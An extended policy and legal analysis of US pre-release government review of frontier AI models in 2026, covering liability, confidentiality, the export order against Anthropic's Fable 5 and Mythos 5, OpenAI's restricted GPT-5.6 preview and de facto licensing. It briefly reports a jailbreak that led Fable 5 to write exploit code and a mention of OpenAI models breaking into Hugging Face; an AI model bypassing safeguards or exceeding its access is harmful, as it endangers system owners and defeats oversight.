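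Renewal of the act has support but no clear route through Congress. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate version had stalled in July. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech. The next stopgap funding bill could include another short extension, but Congress had no agreed plan for that bill as of 30 November, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

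### Whether weights count as threat data

Congress wrote the 2015 act for information like the address of a server that sends out malware, and model weights fit it badly. A flaw that the model finds in a browser is a threat indicator, and a description of how the model exploits that flaw probably is too. But the weights are a tool that could find thousands of flaws, most of them still unknown, rather than a description of any particular threat.

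The act's definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that gives unauthorised access to other people's systems or substantially harms them, and an attacker can use the weights to do both. A lawyer could still argue that the weights qualify because defenders use them to detect vulnerabilities. A court might accept that argument for a model trained only to write patches, but it would be a bold argument for a general-purpose model. Release plans don't fit either definition.

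The House bill would add a definition of AI to the 2015 act and address AI that companies use strictly for cybersecurity. That wording might help a company that shares an AI security tool, but it wouldn't obviously cover the weights of a general-purpose model. For now, a developer should rely on the act to protect its reports of flaws, and on trade-secret law and contracts to protect the model itself.

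### What the executive order adds

Executive Order 14409 calls for government access to come with "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", along with limits on use and disclosure. In the Federal Register text, these terms apply only to government access to covered frontier models, and don't expressly apply to information a developer shares earlier, when it asks whether its model is covered, or to what trusted partners learn later. An open-weight developer that volunteered its model outside the August framework would need to negotiate its own terms.

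The order also creates no enforceable rights and contains no immunity from lawsuits. If an official leaked a developer's test results, even in clear breach of the confidentiality terms, the developer couldn't sue under the order and would need a signed agreement or a claim under some other law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if a statute guarantees the confidentiality of its trade secrets and officials then disclose them. The order is a much weaker guarantee than a statute because it disclaims any enforceable right.

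Wilson Sonsini also points out that the order rules out using its own provisions to create a licence but doesn't mention export controls. The firm calls a model that the NSA has designated for its cyber capabilities "a strong candidate" for those controls. A developer that asks for a designation may therefore be supplying evidence for restricting its model.

### Article 78 of the EU's AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act is clearer about what officials must do. It binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and ask only for information that is strictly necessary. They must also keep that information secure and delete it when they no longer need it, a duty that Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention. Some disclosures that EU trade-secret law allows, such as whistleblowing in the public interest,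 are exempt.

A company could seek damages in the EU's courts if the Commission broke these confidentiality rules and caused it a loss, though it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach. This puts it in a better position than a developer relying on the American order. But Article 78 only imposes a duty of confidentiality, so the Commission can still use a company's own test results to fine it.

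Article 78 doesn't protect the company from private lawsuits either. A new EU directive on defective products lets courts order a company to disclose evidence to an injured person who has a plausible claim. The directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer project would probably qualify for the exemption, but a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not.

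### If the developer publishes and somebody sues

Suppose a developer finds that its open-weight model can take over a common type of pump controller in 55 of 100 attempts once its refusals are removed. The developer sends these results to the government on day 5 of a consultation window and publishes the weights on day 31. Three months later, criminals use the model to shut down a water utility. The utility sues for negligence and wants to prove that the developer knew about the danger.

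If the utility asked the agency for the report under FOIA, it would probably get nothing. But in an American civil case each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, so the utility can ask the developer for its copy of the report and the test logs behind it. FOIA's exemptions don't apply to these demands. A judge might limit who can read the trade secrets in the documents, but the utility's lawyers would still see them. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give an outside firm's report on a data breach to customers suing over the breach, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged for the report.

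The 2015 act wouldn't help the developer much, because it blocks lawsuits over sharing threat information, and this lawsuit is over publishing the weights. The 2002 act would help a little more if the developer had sent its report to the Department of Homeland Security and asked for protection. The utility then couldn't use that submission directly, but it could still use the original test logs, because the act doesn't protect information obtained by other means.

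So the utility could probably get the substance of the report and use it. To win the case, it would also have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and that publication caused the attack. Causation would be hard to show if the criminals could have used another public model. The report might also help the developer by showing that it had warned the government.

The government's reply could do the developer more damage. If an official wrote on day 20 that publication would be dangerous, the utility could show that the developer had ignored an expert warning. A cautious developer might ask officials to comment only by telephone, leaving no record of the advice.

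Apart from that reply, taking part in the window adds fairly little legal risk, because the test logs exist whether or not the developer shares them. A developer that fears lawsuits has more reason to avoid running the test than to skip the window.

### The argument over immunity

Supporters of immunity argue that companies share less when their lawyers worry about liability. The business associations told Congress that how quickly defenders share threat information depends on the legal certainty of the 2015 act. A developer that can be sued for reporting a danger, but not for failing to look for one, has an incentive not to look. Speed also matters more with open weights, because two weeks of legal review uses up nearly half of a 30-day window.

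The objection to immunity is that it could protect a careless developer. The developer could send the government a thousand pages of test results on the first day, publish a dangerous model on the thirty-first, and claim immunity because it had disclosed the results. Suppose retraining the model would cost $5 million and cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and a disaster would cost the developer $1 billion in damages. Retraining would reduce its expected damages by $10 million, so it would have a good reason to retrain. With full immunity, it would owe no damages and retraining would save it nothing, although the danger to everyone else would be the same.

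This deterrent is weaker for small companies. A start-up worth $50 million can't lose more than that in a lawsuit, so retraining would save it only $500,000 on average, too little to justify spending $5 million. Liability still matters for the large companies that publish weights, but it has to influence them before publication because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

Protecting the report by law while leaving the developer liable for the release would resolve most of the disagreement. A 2022 law on cyber incidents similarly keeps companies' reports, and documents created solely to prepare them, out of evidence and discovery in lawsuits, but doesn't shield their ordinary records. A similar rule for consultation windows could also cover the government's reply, so that officials could put their advice in writing. Plaintiffs would lose the report, which is useful evidence, but they could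 still obtain the test logs, and the developer would still have to defend its decision to publish.

### Secret submissions and secret rules

A developer's good reasons for keeping its test results private don't explain why the government should hide the rules for submitting them. According to Protect Democracy, an official told reporters on 3 August, a few days after officials finished the framework, that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Daily Signal reports that defenders of the secrecy have since cited national security and said the document is still evolving.

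The security argument for secrecy is strong for the tests themselves but weak for the rest of the program. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) is otherwise very critical of the order, but accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* likewise argues that officials could protect sensitive details with targeted restrictions and still publish their definition of a covered model. Knowing that definition wouldn't help anyone break into critical systems such as power stations. If the document keeps changing,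 officials could publish each version with a date.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish its AI model evaluation framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In a letter of 9 September led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, 28 organisations, ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates Public Citizen, asked President Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that Trump might withhold some portions for confidentiality or security, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage.

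Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already tried to get the document through FOIA. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the framework, the names of participants and the legal basis for the scheme, but not for the classified benchmark. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. By mid-September the government had sent it 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the framework "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

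The government's main answer came on 30 October, and it was a refusal. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The fullest account comes from a little-known site. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total:

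- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access

The government's case is strongest for the messages about partners. It says it drew the names from confidential customer lists, which are the kind of commercial information that Exemption 4 protects. A court could still ask whether officials can release the criteria without the names.

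The grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The government cites Exemption 1, which covers classified records, although an official had reportedly called the document unclassified in August. That doesn't rule out the exemption, because officials can sometimes classify a record after somebody requests it. The government also relies on the 2015 information-sharing act, but it's hard to see how rules that officials wrote could be threat data that a company shared. Its last ground is Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations and communications with the president. Courts generally don't let agencies use the deliberative part to withhold rules they have adopted, and officials had already presented these rules to companies. The claim about presidential communications may be harder to defeat. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November.

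Congress could settle the question without waiting for a court ruling. In an August letter, a group of senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy within 30 days and for a public framework in statute (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

The secrecy also undermines the order's promise of confidentiality to developers. A company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model needs to know who will see it, what they may do with it and what happens if it leaks. An open-weight developer considering whether to volunteer its model would have to decide without having read the confidentiality terms.

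## What happened to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from two American developers, first Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. All three were closed models, and officials hadn't yet finished the August framework. The cases still matter for open weights, because developers deciding whether to volunteer an unreleased model will want to know what officials do when a model worries them. But some of the government's actions would work differently on open weights, or not at all.

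### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

The government had already had a chance to test these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before the launch, the company worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Something like a consultation had therefore taken place before the release.

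Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then met White House officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the officials decided to cut off access, which Trump approved.

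The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before making either model available outside the United States or to any "foreign person", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, wherever they are, so the letter applied to some of Anthropic's own employees.

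Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models that evening for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter didn't cover. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

Press reports seem to differ on the reason Lutnick gave. Bloomberg found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report of a concern that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Both can be right if the letter named a danger but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the government's concern, and the company had to work out that the Amazon report had prompted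 it.

### Two accounts of what came before the order

Anthropic replied that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws. It later ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

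This is a company's evidence about its own product, but other people with the report could repeat the test. According to the Atlantic Council, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. The government could answer that the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was far more capable than Haiku, so even a small flaw in those safeguards was concerning. That would justify an urgent request for a fix more easily than a worldwide restriction.

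The administration says it did make a request. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico anonymously that officials had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort". In Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic's statement of 12 June doesn't mention any such request and calls the order a misunderstanding.

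On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether officials had invited Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily, and how long officials had waited before issuing the directive (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The answers would show whether the government issued the order after Anthropic refused a voluntary request, which is what a developer considering a voluntary window most needs to know.

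Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, but said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute and grounded in technical facts.

### An unusual use of export law

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign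 person in the world.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. A customer in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, but the weights stay on the host's servers. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if it transfers no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it doesn't have that power yet.

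Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that access amounts to handing over the technology, since foreign laboratories can distil a hosted model by sending it huge numbers of questions. The essay finds this weak because people can also reverse-engineer a finished program to recover its source code, yet the department's rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

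The department would have a stronger case against an open-weight developer. The same essay accepts that giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, so an order would probably have to come before publication. Lutnick's letter arrived three days after Fable 5's launch, which would be too late for open weights. With a consultation window, officials would know when they had to act.

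No court ruled on the export controls. Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers, sued the US government over them on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's complaint that it had lost its most advanced development tool "instantaneously". Anthropic wasn't a party to the suit, and its spokesperson said the company was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case once the government had lifted the controls.

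In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions would get the model back. Lutnick reserved the right to change the annex "at any time".

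The letter is the best evidence in either case that the government decided who could use a model, because it is an official document with a list attached. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed off the market. That order makes sense if officials trusted a list of known defenders more than software filters.

For about two weeks, the shutdown kept the Glasswing partners from using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own systems. Executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google told the administration that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Foreign partners waited longer, and at the end of June Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

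The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the shutdown, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

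Lutnick's final letter set out what Anthropic had agreed to. According to the Atlantic Council, the company would look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic's own post describes wider commitments:

- to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help the testers
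- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them
- to provide teams and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

The first of these commitments is effectively a consultation window. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so it might have offered much of this anyway, but it made these commitments while two of its products were under an export order. It did not commit to waiting for permission to release a model. The Atlantic Council mainly objects that the two sides negotiated in private, which leaves the next company with no guidance.

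### GPT-5.6 and the list of customers

While Anthropic was still negotiating, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to release the models first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said the request came from the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

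OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June but described the government's role more cautiously. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview goes to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing the list does not imply that the government could remove names from it. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number of partners at around 20 and reported that the government had approved them. The claim of customer-by-customer approval therefore comes from press reports, including Altman's leaked remarks, and not from anything OpenAI published.

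The messages about cleared partners that the government refused to give Protect Democracy in October may contain better evidence. If some of them concern GPT-5.6, they would show whether OpenAI sent the list only to inform the government or waited for an answer on each name.

OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it had agreed to a short preview because that was the best way to get to a wide release within weeks. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a public post and said the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

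In OpenAI's own tests, Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but didn't put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of its "Critical" threshold, which marks the most dangerous class of cyber capabilities.

### The reported approval and the White House's denial

On 8 July Axios reported, citing one source, that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order's clause on licensing and said that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

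OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration and praised the government's technical capabilities.

The denial seems legally correct for OpenAI, since no known order required a licence for GPT-5.6. It doesn't apply to Anthropic, which had needed the Commerce Department's permission nine days earlier to restore its models to foreign users. It also doesn't show that OpenAI felt free to launch on 26 June, when the company said the government supported a wider release "barring any concerns" in further testing. That statement leaves open what would have happened if the testers had found any.

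### Developers that didn't wait

The best evidence that companies can decide for themselves would be a developer that refused a government request, released its model and suffered no consequences. Neither of these cases provides that. Anthropic's is the closest, if the White House official is right that it resisted requests for hours, but the company then received an export order.

Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both released updated models in the week of GPT-5.6's public launch without any reported trouble. Axios describes both companies as trying to catch up with the leaders, so officials may have had no reason to ask them to wait. If officials didn't ask, these releases show that the restrictions applied only to some models, but not that a developer can safely refuse such a request.

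GPT-5.5 stayed on the market throughout June, although Anthropic says it could find the same flaws that the Amazon report describes Fable 5 finding. The House members asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether his department had tested them all against the same standard. If other models do have it, the order may have had less to do with what Fable 5 did than with officials' fear of what the underlying model could do without its safeguards.

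These events also came before the August framework, which set a 30-day limit and defined a covered model, so they can't show how officials have treated later models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If a strong model went through the framework and was released on its developer's planned date, that would be good evidence that officials' actions in June were an improvised response to an emergency.

### What caused what

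The immediate causes are fairly clear. Anthropic disabled its models because of the Commerce Department's letter, as both the letter and the company's statement show. OpenAI says it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Altman's post confirms that the company had planned a different launch. OpenAI's announcement also gives a safety reason for a phased release, which is that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use the model. OpenAI might have chosen a slower launch without the request, though probably not one limited to 20 companies.

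It is harder to say whether the order to Anthropic made OpenAI more willing to agree. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it did. It calls it "certain" that OpenAI took note and describes the export controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. OpenAI surely knew about the order. Altman told his staff about the government's request only 12 days after Anthropic's models went offline, and Legion's chief executive had just asked publicly what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

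OpenAI knew about the order, but that doesn't mean the order made it cooperate. OpenAI also wanted to influence the framework that officials were writing, and cooperating would have helped with that even if no one had feared an export order. Its public statements don't mention such a fear. Messages in which officials raised export controls, or notes from OpenAI's own discussions, would be evidence either way. The absence of public records like these proves little, because OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose two products and wouldn't have needed anyone to state the threat.

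The government's motives towards Anthropic are also unclear, because the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its decision in March to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California found in August that this was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

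That dispute makes it easier to suspect that officials treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have another company. But the export order came from a different department, which had a testing agreement with Anthropic, and it followed a specific report from Amazon. The request to OpenAI two weeks later also suggests that officials were worried about cyber capabilities in general. Although critical, the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

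It is also unclear whether either restriction made anyone safer. Anthropic improved a classifier and OpenAI made changes that Altman didn't specify, but both companies could have continued this work after launch, which an open-weight developer couldn't do. A request like the one to OpenAI would therefore have a stronger safety justification for an open-weight model. It would also burden the developer more, because a developer can't publish weights to only 20 approved customers. The developer could offer those customers hosted access or confidential copies, but the open release would have to wait until officials had no more concerns.

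## When informal pressure becomes licensing

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, and no known law required it to agree. Whether such a request amounts to licensing depends on what the company could expect if it refused. De facto licensing means that developers can't in practice release a model without government approval, even though no law requires that approval. It usually comes about through jawboning, which is informal pressure on a company to do something the government hasn't ordered by law. But officials are allowed to try to persuade companies, and a warning that a model can break into banks may be entirely justified, so pressure alone doesn't prove that a consultation window has become a licence.

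### Why a company might obey a request

A company is most likely to comply with a request when the official making it can hurt the company in some other way. Even if nobody has threatened the company, a small chance of a large penalty can be enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that waiting three weeks would cost a developer $40 million in lost sales. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that releasing the model over an objection would lead to an order or a lost contract costing it $1 billion. The expected loss from releasing is $50 million, so it waits. At 2%, the expected loss would be $20 million, and it would release the model.

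Unclear rules make the risk look larger, because a developer can't show that it has met a standard it can't read. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that the order against Anthropic came with no published threshold, no technical finding and no way to contest its scope.

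A company also expects blame if it releases a model despite an objection and somebody uses the model in an attack. If it waits, much of the harm falls on others who may never notice it, such as a hospital that could have found a flaw sooner.

Other companies learn from what happens to the first one. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order was adding to concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene.

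### The levers officials hold

Export controls are the fastest way to apply pressure, because the Commerce Department can write to one company in secret and demand immediate compliance. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent "is informed" letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. A plausible power is almost as effective as a certain one for applying pressure, since few companies would risk prosecution to find out whether a letter is valid.

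Pressure through procurement is slower and quieter. A federal agency can choose another supplier without accusing anyone, and private buyers may follow. *The Wrong Lever*, by the commentator adakonig, recounts a warning from Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's AI Action Plan and later joined OpenAI. Ball argued that blocking agencies from using Chinese models also sent a message to regulated companies. A bank might drop a model for that reason even though no rule requires it to.

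A supply-chain designation goes further because it also marks a company as a security risk to its other customers. Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was lawful, but the company had to deal with it in the meantime. Rivals can gain from these disputes. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for AI services on classified systems one day after the government acted against Anthropic over similar negotiations.

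Investigations are expensive and distracting for a company even if they find nothing. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The law firm Ropes & Gray suggests that companies check whether their own agents might exceed their authorized access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a developer could reasonably worry about how prosecutors would treat an accidental break-in. But there is no public evidence that officials have offered leniency in return for a delayed release.

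### Five tests, applied to 2026

Officials' motives are hard to observe, but some of their actions and the companies' actions are visible. The table applies five tests to the two cases from June. Both cases came before the August framework, so its 30-day limit is used here only for comparison.

| Test | What would point to licensing | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone release over an objection? | Officials object repeatedly and nobody goes ahead | The order came after release | No, OpenAI agreed to a limited preview |
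| Do delays outlast the window? | Waits of more than 30 days | Controls lasted 18 days | Public launch came 13 days late |
| Do officials set conditions? | Release depends on accepting terms | Yes | Yes, a limited preview at the government's request |
| Do officials punish refusal? | A company says no and then suffers for it | Disputed | Nobody refused |
| Do companies wait for approval? | The launch date depends on an official's answer | Yes, for foreign users, by law | Apparently, though the White House denies that it gave permission |

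No developer is known to have released a model over a government objection. This is weak evidence of licensing, because it would also be true if officials had rarely objected. The share of objections that made a developer wait would be more useful. The window would work as a veto if officials objected to ten models and all ten developers held back, but not if they objected to two and one developer released anyway without penalty. Neither the government nor the companies publish these numbers.

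The record on delay is the most favourable to the government, but the 30-day limit covers only the government's own access. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that a developer and the government might keep a model among trusted partners and never release it widely. The gap between the planned and actual launch dates is a better measure of delay.

Conditions are easier to document. According to Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June states that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its two models, without elaborating. This is consultation if "releases" means telling officials about a launch, but close to licensing if it means agreeing the date with them. For GPT-5.6, Steptoe, another law firm, reports that the list of about 20 approved organisations wasn't public and that nobody could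 apply to join it, whereas a formal licensing system would normally accept applications.

Whether officials punished a refusal depends on what happened in the hours before the order to Anthropic. Presidential adviser David Sacks says the company refused to patch the jailbreak, while Anthropic says it received only a spoken account of a narrow one. Both could be true, although Transformer concludes otherwise, because a company might well decline to patch a flaw that nobody had shown it in writing. Ball, quoted by Steptoe, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkishness. Even on Sacks's account, Anthropic refused to patch a model already on sale rather than to delay a new one, though that distinction might not reassure other developers.

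OpenAI's behaviour looks like waiting for approval. The Center for American Progress says the reported "green light" formalised government approval of releases, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from one disputed report. It is also unclear whether OpenAI waited out of fear. Just Security argues that leading companies may want this kind of partnership because it lets them benefit from the state's legitimacy and keep out smaller competitors. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations.

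Together, the tests suggest that the government had something very close to licensing power over two companies' models for a few weeks in June and July. Too little is public about what has happened to models since August to establish that a standing system exists.

### Whether licensing already exists

The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. In its view, the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It worries about favouritism that outsiders couldn't detect. In its hypothetical example, officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The centre's claim that the administration is individually approving the latest models is less well supported, since it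 rests mainly on the two cases from June.

The Foundation for American Innovation post reached a similar conclusion on 26 June. When Trump signed the order, its author had argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary licensing regime, and now saw the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The White House denies that it licenses models, and the text of the order supports the denial. Critics can reply that officials restricted Anthropic's models ten days later under a different law.

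Others see the order as groundwork for a proper legal regime. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the licensing clause rules out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, but that the same section creates what a workable mandatory system would need, a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This is compatible with the critics' view, since they object mostly to the lack of public rules and court review.

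Ropes & Gray describes how the scheme could become mandatory in practice without threats. Voluntary frameworks that most of an industry joins tend to become the standard of care, so a company that stays out risks its reputation as its peers take part. Insurers and courts might eventually expect careful developers to allow 30 days of government testing. Companies would then wait for the tests even if officials never pressed them to.

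### Persuasion and coercion in US law

The Supreme Court has dealt with informal pressure mainly in cases about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban books, but in its notices it thanked the distributor in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done, and he stopped selling the books. The Court looked at the practical effect of the notices rather than the commission's formal powers, and held that this was unconstitutional censorship.

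In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the regulator had much more power over the companies she approached. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the group. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten a company to punish or suppress someone's speech. Relevant factors include the official's tone and authority over the company, whether the company understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The association still received no compensation, because an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages.

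*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is for anyone else to sue. Two states and five social media users sued over federal officials pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. They hadn't shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the removals, or that it was likely to cause more.

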